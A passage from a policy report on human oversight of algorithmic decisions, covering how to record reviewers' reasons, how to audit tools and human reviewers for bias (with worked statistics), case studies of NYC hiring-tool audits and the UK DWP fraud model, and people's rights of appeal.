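For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS checklist includes independent review by more than one person, a documented way to resolve disagreements and a record of how often reviewers disagree. Seeing the first officer's decision may influence the second officer, just as a tool's recommendation would. Having them decide separately avoids this but takes longer, and two officers who share a stereotype will still agree.

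### A record of one case

The checklist also includes decision logs, analysis of every override and evidence that each decision can be traced to its grounds. Sargeant and colleagues would add the tool's uncertainty, whether it triggered a warning, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. The table combines these in an invented record for the loan applicant from the start of this report, whose income fell during parental leave.

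| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 4471 | Links the record to group data stored separately |
| Reason for review | Score within 30 points of the cut-off | Shows whether the routing rule burdens one group |
| Tool version | 3.2, in use since 1 September 2026 | Separates the effects of a new model from changes in officers' behaviour |
| Information shown | Income, debts, employment and payment record; name, photo and sex hidden; uncertainty warning displayed with the score | Shows what could have influenced the officer |
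| Provisional judgement | Approve; confidence 3 out of 5; entered at 10:07 | Shows the officer's view before the recommendation |
| Recommendation | Refuse; score 580, cut-off 600; displayed at 10:07 | Preserves the tool's output |
| Final judgement | Approve; entered at 10:12 | Shows the override and its direction |
| Reason | Outdated data. The tool used last year's income of €19,000. Payslips for the past three months show €2,600 a month since the applicant returned from leave | Another officer can check it against the file |
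| Strongest fact against the decision | One missed card payment in March | Shows whether the officer considered both sides |
| Time spent | 12 minutes | Helps to identify reviews too short for a proper check |
| Reviewer code | R17 | Allows comparison between officers without displaying names |

If the officer had written only "Approved after careful consideration", nobody could check the reason or apply it to the next applicant with the same problem. Recording a specific reason would also help the bank find a fault in the tool. If many officers cite outdated income after parental leave, the bank should change the data the tool uses instead of relying on officers to notice each case.

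The computer can fill in most of these fields. The officer supplies the two judgements, the confidence rating, the reason and the fact against it. The system should lock the provisional judgement once the recommendation appears, so that the officer cannot change it to match. If the tool writes an explanation for each applicant, the bank needs to store the exact text, because a later version of the tool may word it differently.

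Explanations can mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many override forms require a reason only when the reviewer rejects the recommendation, so a busy officer can save time by agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

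Requiring staff to fill in a form only for overrides also leaves most decisions unexplained. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration actions, which staff can accept or reject. The campaign group Privacy International complained about the tool to a regulator, and in its press release it quotes representatives of people in immigration detention as saying that officials sometimes accept recommendations "without any reasons given". An assessor who finds no reason can't tell whether the official checked the file and agreed or accepted the recommendation without checking.

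The solution is to use the same form for agreeing with the algorithm and overriding it, and to show the form before the officer chooses. The officer records the strongest fact for the decision and the strongest fact against it. An officer who agrees with a refusal because of an old debt would then have to look for evidence of repayment.

If a full explanation takes two minutes, the four officers in the earlier example would spend 8 of their combined 24 hours a day writing explanations for the 240 refusals. Two short entries that take 30 seconds in total per refusal would reduce this to 2 hours. The bank has to include this time in its staffing plan, or officers will have less time for the review that the form is supposed to document. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do no other tasks while they review.

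### Whether required reasons improve decisions

Sargeant and colleagues think that requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the algorithm is likely to be the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping. They add that researchers still need to study which forms of documentation improve decisions.

Experiments on accountability and motivation give indirect support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. This fits the evidence mentioned earlier that people who feel accountable use more information.

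People may also be less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the nine studies had no incentive to check the recommendations properly.

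However, expertise alone is not enough. In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

These results make it plausible that written reasons reduce automation bias, but they do not separate the effect of writing a reason from that of expertise or a personal stake. They are even weaker evidence about whether written reasons reduce discrimination. An officer who has to justify a decision may notice that it rests on a stereotype, or may keep the decision and find a more acceptable reason for it.

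A bank can test its own form by randomly assigning files to two versions, one requiring reasons only for overrides and one requiring them for every decision. It can include test files with wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch. To reliably detect an increase in the share caught from 30% to 50%, it would need about 95 such files for each version in each group, and more if a few officers handle most of them. As in the earlier trial, it would also need files with correct recommendations.

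### Stock reasons and later justifications

Officers who complete hundreds of forms will start to reuse phrases. "Insufficient stability" may fit almost any refusal, and a drop-down menu makes it easy to pick the first option. Requiring officers to cite a figure, date or document from the file makes stock reasons harder to use. The bank can also search for identical wording and check whether vague reasons are more common for one group of applicants.

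Even a specific reason may not be the real one, because an officer can decide on instinct and then search the file for support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* raises a similar problem with automated decisions, where an explanation may only make the decision look better without describing it. Time stamps can show that an officer wrote a reason days after the decision, perhaps following a complaint, but not what the officer was thinking at the time.

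Suppose a bank's officers refuse 60% of immigrants who have been in their job for under a year, but only 20% of citizens with equally short employment and similar finances. If the officers cite "short employment" for all these refusals, each reason is true but does not explain the difference between the groups. The bank can find this pattern only if it compares everyone with a short employment record, including the people its officers approved.

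### Surveillance and targets

A log with times and reviewer codes also lets managers monitor staff. Officers who expect managers to use it against them may agree with the tool because agreement is easier to defend. The EDPS warns that reviewers can act freely only if they do not fear consequences for overriding. It recommends looking for the causes of an error in the system's design, the procedures and the workload before blaming an individual.

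A bank could give analysts only the reviewer codes and let a named person outside the officers' line of management identify an officer for a stated reason, such as suspected discrimination. It should not rank officers on a handful of overrides. It should also be careful with records of how long officers spend on each file, because officers will rush if managers reward speed, and can leave a file open while they do something else if managers set a minimum time.

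Targets can distort decisions more directly. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking its debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number issued. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

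The EDPS checklist gives override frequency as an example of a performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. Override frequency helps show where to look, but managers can easily turn it into a target. Suppose a bank expects officers to override 10% of recommendations, and an officer with 200 files has overridden 8. The officer can meet the target by reversing 12 more. If those 12 applicants are immigrants whom the tool would have approved, the monthly report will improve while the disparity grows. A ceiling on overrides would discourage officers from correcting real mistakes. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that it sets no targets for how often staff accept or reject IPIC's recommendations.

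The error detection rate is harder to manipulate. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tell screeners at once whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, provided the tests do not affect real cases. A bank could add invented applications from each group, with a mix of wrong approvals, wrong refusals and correct recommendations. An officer who overrides at random to meet a target would then reverse correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The invented applications have to look real, or officers will learn to recognise them and check only those carefully.

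## Auditing the whole decision, including the human step

An audit is a systematic test of a decision process against stated criteria, done by someone who does not run the process day to day. If a bank records the tool's recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for that decision in each case, an auditor can test the tool, the officers and the combined outcome separately.

| Audit of | Question | What it misses |
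|---|---|---|
| The tool | Do recommendations differ between groups? | Everything officers change |
| The reviewers | Do officers respond differently to the same recommendation, depending on the applicant's group? | Bias that officers pass on by agreeing with the tool |
| The combined outcome | Do comparable applicants get the same result? | Which step caused a disparity, and disparities that cancel out |

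A discriminatory process can pass an audit that covers only the tool. In an earlier example, a tool approved 40% of each group, but after officers' overrides, group B's approval rate was 84% of group A's.

### Following every case from the start

The auditor first has to decide which people to include. Suppose 1,100 people in group A and 1,250 in group B start that bank's online application. Only 1,000 in each group finish it, because the form requires a document that more people in group B lack.

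| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B's rate to A's, among everyone who started | Ratio among those the tool scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started an application | 1,100 | 1,250 | – | – |
| Scored by the tool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 | – |
| Recommended for approval | 400 | 400 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Approved after review | 500 | 420 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

An audit of the tool would report a ratio of 1.00, while an audit of everyone who tried to get a loan would report 0.74. The table also shows that the form lowered the ratio to 0.88 and the officers lowered it further. The auditor should write down the population, stages and measures before seeing any results, so that the bank can't pick the most flattering column afterwards.

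### How many overrides an audit needs

The next step is to compare overrides in both directions. In this example, officers reversed 5% of recommended approvals in group A and 10% in group B. They reversed 20% of recommended refusals in group A and 10% in group B.

Differences like these can arise by chance, so the auditor should work out beforehand how many cases each group needs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two reversal rates that the audit has to tell apart, then:

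cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 recommended approvals per group. If 40% of applicants are recommended for approval, that requires about 1,075 applicants per group.

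The bank's 400 cases per group fall slightly short and give a power of about 77%, so the audit would miss a real difference somewhat more often than planned. This does not invalidate a difference that the auditor does find, and the split in this example, 20 reversals against 40, is statistically significant. For the refusals, where the rates are 20% and 10%, about 200 cases per group would be enough.

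Smaller differences take far more data to detect. Distinguishing 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 recommended approvals per group. A small lender can combine several months of cases, but only if the model and screen stayed the same. The formula treats cases as independent, so the auditor needs more cases if one or two officers handle most of one group's files.

### Test files with known errors

An auditor using real files can't be sure whether officers had good reasons to reverse more approvals in group B, and the bank rarely knows which decisions were right. Invented applications like those described earlier can remove both doubts.

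The auditor writes an application with a clear right answer, then makes a copy that differs only in the applicant's name and place of birth. Both versions get the same recommendation from the tool, and that recommendation is right in some files and wrong in others. The system assigns the versions to officers at random and never shows both to the same person. The table gives invented results for 100 files of each type in each group.

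| Tool's recommendation | Officers reversed it, group A | Officers reversed it, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong approval | 30 | 50 |
| Right refusal | 5 | 5 |
| Right approval | 5 | 5 |

Officers caught 90 of the 200 errors in each group, so the overall detection rate was 45% for both and shows no disparity. But they caught a larger share of the errors that harmed group A than of those that harmed group B, and a larger share of the errors that favoured group B than of those that favoured group A. Both differences disadvantage group B, and differences between the applicants can't explain them because the files were otherwise identical.

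These 800 files would take 80 hours at six minutes each, so the bank would have to spread them over several weeks. It would also have to remove them before they trigger letters or entries in a credit register. Test files work less well where officers phone applicants, because the applicants in the files are invented. They also reveal only the kinds of error the auditor thought to plant, so a test with outdated incomes does not measure whether officers catch forged payslips.

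### Differences between reviewers

If 30 officers each review 50 recommended refusals, and all have the same underlying tendency to reverse 10%, one or two officers will reverse nine or more by chance, and about one officer will reverse at most one. A league table would show reversal rates from about 2% to 18%, even though the officers' underlying tendencies are the same.

The auditor can instead test whether the rates vary more than chance would explain. In this example, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the officers' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points (the square root of 8² − 4.2²). This works only if officers receive similar cases, ideally through random assignment.

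The auditor should then compare the groups within each officer's files and average the results. If the disparity disappears, the groups are going to different officers, as in the earlier example of the two branches. If the disparity appears in most officers' files, a shared instruction or stereotype is more likely. If it seems to come from a few officers, the bank can give them extra test files, because their ordinary caseloads will rarely contain enough overrides to show whether they treat the groups differently.

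### Auditing without data on ethnicity

Many organisations do not know their applicants' ethnicity, but a national statistics office can link case numbers to population records and return only totals, as happened in the Dutch student-grant audit. Holstege and colleagues report that, as safeguards, Statistics Netherlands rounded counts to the nearest ten and did not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. Such counts are precise enough to compare stages but not individual reviewers, because an officer who reverses five refusals, for example, would have too few cases to publish.

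An auditor can also infer sex or ethnicity from names, but errors in the inference make disparities look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. If the groups are the same size and the auditor's software misclassifies 20% of each, the measured rates are 47.6% and 40.4%, and the ratio rises to 0.85. A process that fails the four-fifths rule would then appear to pass. Inferred labels may suit an audit of reviewers better than an audit of the tool, since an officer who reacts to a foreign-sounding name is also guessing ethnicity from the name.

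Auditors can use clustering to look for disadvantaged groups without any such labels. The free tool that Holstege and colleagues published needs only the case data, the algorithm's output and a measure, such as the share of people labelled high risk. It starts with everyone in one cluster, then takes the cluster in which the measure varies most and splits it into two sets of people with similar characteristics. It keeps the split if both sets are large enough, and repeats the process until no cluster can be split further.

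In the Dutch data for 2014, the tool found three clusters of students. In one of them, 50% of students were labelled high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in the high-risk cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. An estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two clusters. The tool could not supply the figures on origin, which came from Statistics Netherlands' totals. Without them, an auditor could only have suspected the link with origin from the cluster's description.

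The main danger is false alarms, because the method searches for clusters that differ and so finds them even in random data. When Holstege and colleagues simulated data without bias, the clusters still appeared to differ substantially, but the differences vanished in data that the tool had not used to form them. They therefore formed clusters with 80% of the Dutch data and tested them on the other 20%. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For five independent tests, lowering the level from 5% to 1% reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 23% to about 5%. Both precautions make the tool more likely to miss a real difference.

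Even a statistically sound difference may not be bias. The Dutch agency calculated its risk score mainly from education, age and distance from parents. The tool clustered students by the same characteristics, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different scores.

The choice of population matters here too. In the 2019 data, the tool found a high-risk cluster in which an estimated 36% of students had a non-European background, compared with 14% in the other cluster. But among all recipients that year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be labelled high-risk. The clustering had left out the "unknown" category, which included many immigrants.

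An auditor could also apply clustering to the human step to find types of applicants whose refusals officers seldom reverse. But this would take many reviewed cases. Holstege and colleagues required at least 5,000 students per cluster for 2014, while the agency had manually reviewed only 3,179.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor tests it for bias every year and the employer publishes a summary of the audit and notifies candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

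The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor can compare how often each group scores above the median. The law does not require tests for age or disability.

An audit can satisfy these rules without examining what recruiters do. HackerRank, which runs coding tests for employers, has a system that flags suspected cheating. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) reports that the system passed. HackerRank says the system never rejects anyone automatically, because its customers can check the evidence and decide. The audit contains no data on those decisions, so it cannot show whether recruiters examine the evidence against some candidates but reject others on the flag alone.

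The audit also counts *not* being flagged as the outcome. The system left 86.0% of Hispanic candidates and 76.2% of Black candidates unflagged, a ratio of 0.89, which is above four-fifths. That means it flagged 14.0% of Hispanic candidates and 23.8% of Black candidates, so it flagged Black candidates at 1.7 times the rate of Hispanic candidates.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. In the overall table, 83.5% of Asian and 77.4% of white candidates were not flagged, but in the breakdown by sex the two groups' rates are roughly reversed. The breakdown also lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, although the overall table counts only 1,070 Black candidates. These may be copying errors, but they make the summary hard to rely on.

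Human discretion can also put a tool outside the law's scope. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score equally with the CV can therefore decide that the tool needs no audit, even though the recruiters may be using the score in a biased way.

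*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have no tool or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the handling of complaints, among other problems. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city department had found one. These findings concern compliance with the law, so they do not show whether the hiring was biased.

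### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, which they later repay. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. A member of staff then approves or refuses each flagged request.

DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), finds "minimal concerns" of discrimination and calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". DWP argues that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random check. When staff approve a flagged request, the payment typically reaches the claimant one day late. Demanding evidence from everyone instead would burden all honest claimants.

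The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and reports how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused payment. Multiplying the two (last column below) gives the disparity in refusals after both steps.

| Group and comparison group | Referred by the model | Refused by staff once referred | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (compared with 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
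| Aged 55–65 (compared with 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples (compared with single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

Staff reduced the disparity for people aged 55–65, increased it for the youngest claimants and left it almost unchanged for non-UK nationals. Whether they were right depends on how much fraud there was in each group. The assessment has a serious weakness here because it counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the payment, even if that refusal was wrong.

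Suppose 20% of referred requests are fraudulent among both UK and non-UK nationals, but staff refuse 20% of those from UK nationals and 30% of those from non-UK nationals, because they cannot read foreign documents. By DWP's measure, the model would be right 1.5 times as often about non-UK nationals. The staff's bias would then seem to justify the model's higher referral rate for them.

Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and staff approved about the same share of referred requests in both groups. Even if every staff decision was correct, needless referrals were therefore more than twice as common among non-UK nationals.

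DWP also considers it good when both of its measures point in the same direction. Couples pass this test because both their figures are below 1. But if staff refused 40% of the single claimants referred to them, they refused only about 10% of the couples, so nine in ten referrals of couples would have been needless, compared with six in ten for single claimants.

DWP mixes random low-risk requests with the high-risk ones and does not tell staff the risk rating, or even that the model made the referral. This part of the process is well designed, because staff cannot simply defer to a score. Unlike test files, these requests have no known right answer. Hiding the score also does not remove prejudice about a claimant's nationality. DWP could look for such prejudice by comparing refusals by nationality among the random requests, but its assessment does not do this. Currie and Spring (2025), in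 *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, add that DWP sets no minimum or maximum time for reviewing a flagged claim.

Too few flagged claimants answered DWP's optional equality questions for it to measure disparities by race, sex or disability. Age is the only legally protected characteristic it tested. In evidence to Parliament, Amnesty International said DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the model is proportionate, since it directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias.

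DWP replies that "real people always make the final call", and it withholds technical details that might help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide the model's inputs, but a weaker one for hiding refusal rates by group, since a fraudster could learn little from them about how to avoid detection.

DWP promised to retrain the model because of the disparities by age and nationality, but it did not announce any test of the staff. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review, and had again said that staff would make all the decisions.

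### Independence, access and the duty to act

HackerRank ran its own bias tests, and BABL AI checked them for a fee. BABL AI states that the fee did not depend on the verdict, but a company can still replace an auditor the following year if it dislikes the verdict. A bank could reduce this pressure by appointing an auditor for several years and having the auditor report to its board rather than to the team that runs the tool. The auditor should also choose the samples and write the test files, because a team that knows which files are tests can prepare for them.

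An independent auditor still needs access to the right records. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined DWP's model and took no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP showed it classified information and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA may have seen good evidence that it cannot publish. But leaving nationality out of a model does not prevent a disparity, and DWP's own figures show one. An auditor of the whole process needs the referrals, the staff's decisions and the data on groups, and should publish at least the totals.

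Data protection authorities can demand such records. The European authorities plan a joint action on recruitment in 2027 and could use it to ask employers for recruiters' decisions as well as the tools' scores.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audits but not to correct the problems the audits find. An organisation can set its own rule for acting on the results before an audit begins. For example, a bank could decide that if reversal rates differ between groups by at least 3 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant, a named director must find the cause within 30 days. If the cause is the officers' decisions, a second officer would check every override that harms an applicant, until a new audit shows that the difference has gone. The bank should also decide in advance whether it will reopen past refusals, since correcting the process doesn't help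 applicants who have already been turned down.

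## Giving people an appeal that works

An audit can show that a bank's officers treat two groups differently, but it doesn't give loans to the people they wrongly refused. An appeal lets an affected person have the decision reconsidered and changed. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* uses the wider term "redress", which also covers compensation and applies to communities as well as individuals.

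An appeal can provide a remedy, and it can also bring in facts that the reviewer never had. Suppose the loan applicant's file had contained only last year's tax return, which showed a low income because she had been on parental leave. Even a careful officer might have refused her, and a second check of the same file would have repeated the mistake. Only she knew that she was back at work and had payslips to prove it.

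The bank can also learn about its own process from appeals. If 40 people in a month win for the same reason, the tool or the officers' instructions probably have a fault. But each person who appeals sees only one decision. The Dutch students' lawyers noticed that nearly all their clients had a migration background, but it took an audit to find which step caused most of the disparity.

### From the refusal letter to similar cases

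People first need to be told that a decision has been made about them, that a tool influenced it and that they can object. Some organisations can't tell them this because they misunderstand their own process. The UK's information regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A rejected candidate may then assume that a recruiter read their CV.

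The letter also has to give reasons that the person can answer. "You did not meet our lending criteria" gives the applicant nothing to respond to. If the letter instead says "We used an income of €19,000 from last year; with €26,000 you would have reached our cut-off", she knows which document to send. In *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the UK government adviser Tom Crick, writing in a personal capacity, warns that a general explanation of a system may reveal little about an individual case. If an officer took the decision, the letter should include the officer's reason too. Otherwise, an applicant could correct her income and lose again because the officer had refused her over a gap in employment.

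A short deadline is harder on some people than others. Two weeks may be enough for an employee who can download a payslip, but not for someone who needs a certificate from a foreign tax office. The bank could let people appeal by phone within the deadline and send the evidence later. It could also pay for an interpreter or refer applicants to an independent adviser.

The person who decides an appeal should not have made the original decision and needs the power to reverse it. This person may still defer to a colleague's refusal, just as a reviewer may defer to a tool. The bank can reduce this risk by having the appeal officer record a judgement on the file and the new evidence before seeing the earlier decisions. But if the bank's manual is faulty, a new officer who follows it will probably make the same mistake, so some appeals should go to someone outside the bank.

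A slow appeal can harm people even when they win. If a welfare office stops a benefit of €900 a month and takes four months to decide an appeal, a successful claimant has gone without €3,600 and may have fallen behind on the rent. The office could keep paying until it decides, but if 40 of 100 appeals fail, it must then try to recover €144,000. Deciding within a month would cut that to €36,000. A bank can't lend the money while a loan applicant's appeal is pending, but it can hold the interest rate it quoted.

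Finally, the organisation should look for other people affected by the same mistake. If the applicant wins because the tool used an outdated income figure after parental leave, the bank can search its records for other refusals with the same fault and reopen them without waiting for appeals. The Dutch government did this when it reversed about 10,000 student-grant decisions after one court ruling.

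### Legal rights to contest and to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person's rights over a solely automated decision depend on which exception allows it. If the decision is based on a contract or explicit consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision, as it might for a welfare office, the article requires "suitable measures" to protect people but does not list these three rights.

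*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) calls Article 22 of the GDPR "an unenforceable second-class right". The article's 1995 predecessor was rarely enforced and easy to circumvent. But regulators do sometimes enforce Article 22. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not given its riders the required safeguards against automated decisions.

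People can contest a decision more effectively if they know how the organisation reached it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case that the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An earlier court had found that the credit company failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires.

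The EU court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can tell which of their data it used. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the letter about the €26,000 income does, but handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

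Article 86 of the AI Act will extend the right to an explanation to many decisions that people make with a tool's help. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not give the person a right to have the decision changed.

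It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the recent delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so anyone who relies on the article before 2 December 2027 will probably face a dispute.

California's privacy regulations let people opt out of some automated decisions. The National Law Review reports that a business may not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Secure Privacy's *CPRA ADMT Regulations 2026* notes that the rules cover tools that substantially replace human decision-making, but not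 those that only assist it.

| Rule | Does it cover a decision in which a person took a real part? | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No | Human intervention, a chance to state a view and a right to contest |
| GDPR right to an explanation, as in the Austrian case | Generally no | An explanation good enough to challenge the decision |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes | An explanation, but no right to a new decision |
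| California's regulations | No | An opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision |

A bank that adds a loan officer may therefore remove the applicant's right to contest the decision under Article 22, even if the officer added the bias. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling limits this effect where the officer draws strongly on a score, and discrimination law still applies. But Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no individual right to learn about the person whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A bank that wants appeals to catch its reviewers' bias should let everyone it refuses appeal.

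Article 22 may also change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for the package that would amend the GDPR. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

### The UK committee's proposals on remedies

The UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved. Some people harmed by AI will therefore be unable to get redress. The committee also criticised developers for passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

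The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says the lack of effective ways to challenge decisions threatens people's rights. The committee wants stronger, clearer rules on automated decisions and an independent body that can receive concerns about AI and punish wrongdoing. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for.

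The committee also held that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Crick explains that it expects anyone reviewing an automated outcome to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, and adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. An organisation can apply the same test to the people who decide its appeals.

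These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond to them. A single body could notice patterns in complaints that would otherwise go to several regulators. But it would hear only from people who complain, and some groups may complain less than others.

### When one group appeals more often

An appeal is another human step, so it can add bias too. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two groups. 20% of those in group A appeal, but only 10% of those in group B do. If half of the appeals in each group succeed, the bank overturns 50 wrongful refusals in group A and 25 in group B.

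| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 500 | 500 |
| Appeal | 100 | 50 |
| Win | 50 | 25 |
| Still wrongly refused | 450 | 475 |

The number in the third row comes from a simple product:

refusals put right = wrongful refusals × share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

The groups started with the same number of wrongful refusals, and the appeal officers treated them alike, but group B ended with 25 more than group A. An auditor who looked only at the appeals office would see a 50% success rate in both groups and find no disparity. If the officers also believed group B less often and upheld 40% of its appeals, they would correct only 20 of its wrongful refusals. Abolishing appeals would close the gap but would leave 75 more people wrongly refused.

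Research on American property taxes shows unequal appeals in practice. Homeowners pay tax on an official estimate of their home's value, and they can appeal if they think it is too high. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) compared these estimates with market prices and found that, within areas of about 1,200 people, the average minority homeowner's estimate was 5–6% higher relative to the market price than a non-minority neighbour's. This was surprising because most assessors probably don't know a homeowner's race.

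Appeals may help to explain racial gaps in property tax assessments. In Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments*, Avenancio-León and Howard summarize their study of records covering 3.5 million appeals in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically received a smaller reduction if they won.

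Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Black Tax on Homeownership* describes residents of colour as 1% less likely to appeal and 2% less likely to win, with reductions 2–3% smaller. These figures could be percentages or percentage points. If they are percentages, the three gaps combined leave residents of colour with about 5% less relief. If they are percentage points and 10% of white homeowners appeal, the first gap alone means that residents of colour appeal a tenth less often.

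Even small gaps can add up, because a successful appeal may lower the starting point for later assessments. If one group's assessments grow 0.3% a year faster than another's, they will be about 6% higher after 20 years.

The study shows that an appeal process open to everyone can help one group more than another. It does not show that the officials who decide appeals are biased, since some homeowners may have had a better lawyer or stronger evidence. The differences in appeals support the explanation for the 5–6% gap but do not prove it. The study also did not test a tool with human reviewers.

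Appeals are only part of the problem. Across a whole tax jurisdiction, Black and Hispanic residents faced a tax burden 10–13% higher for the same public services, according to an abstract of *The Assessment Gap*. Besides appeals, the cause was that assessments reflected differences between neighbourhoods less closely than market prices did. *The Assessment Gap* estimates that basing assessments on price indexes for small areas would reduce the inequality by at least 55–70%. A more accurate first decision also helps people who would never appeal.

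### How few insurance refusals people appeal

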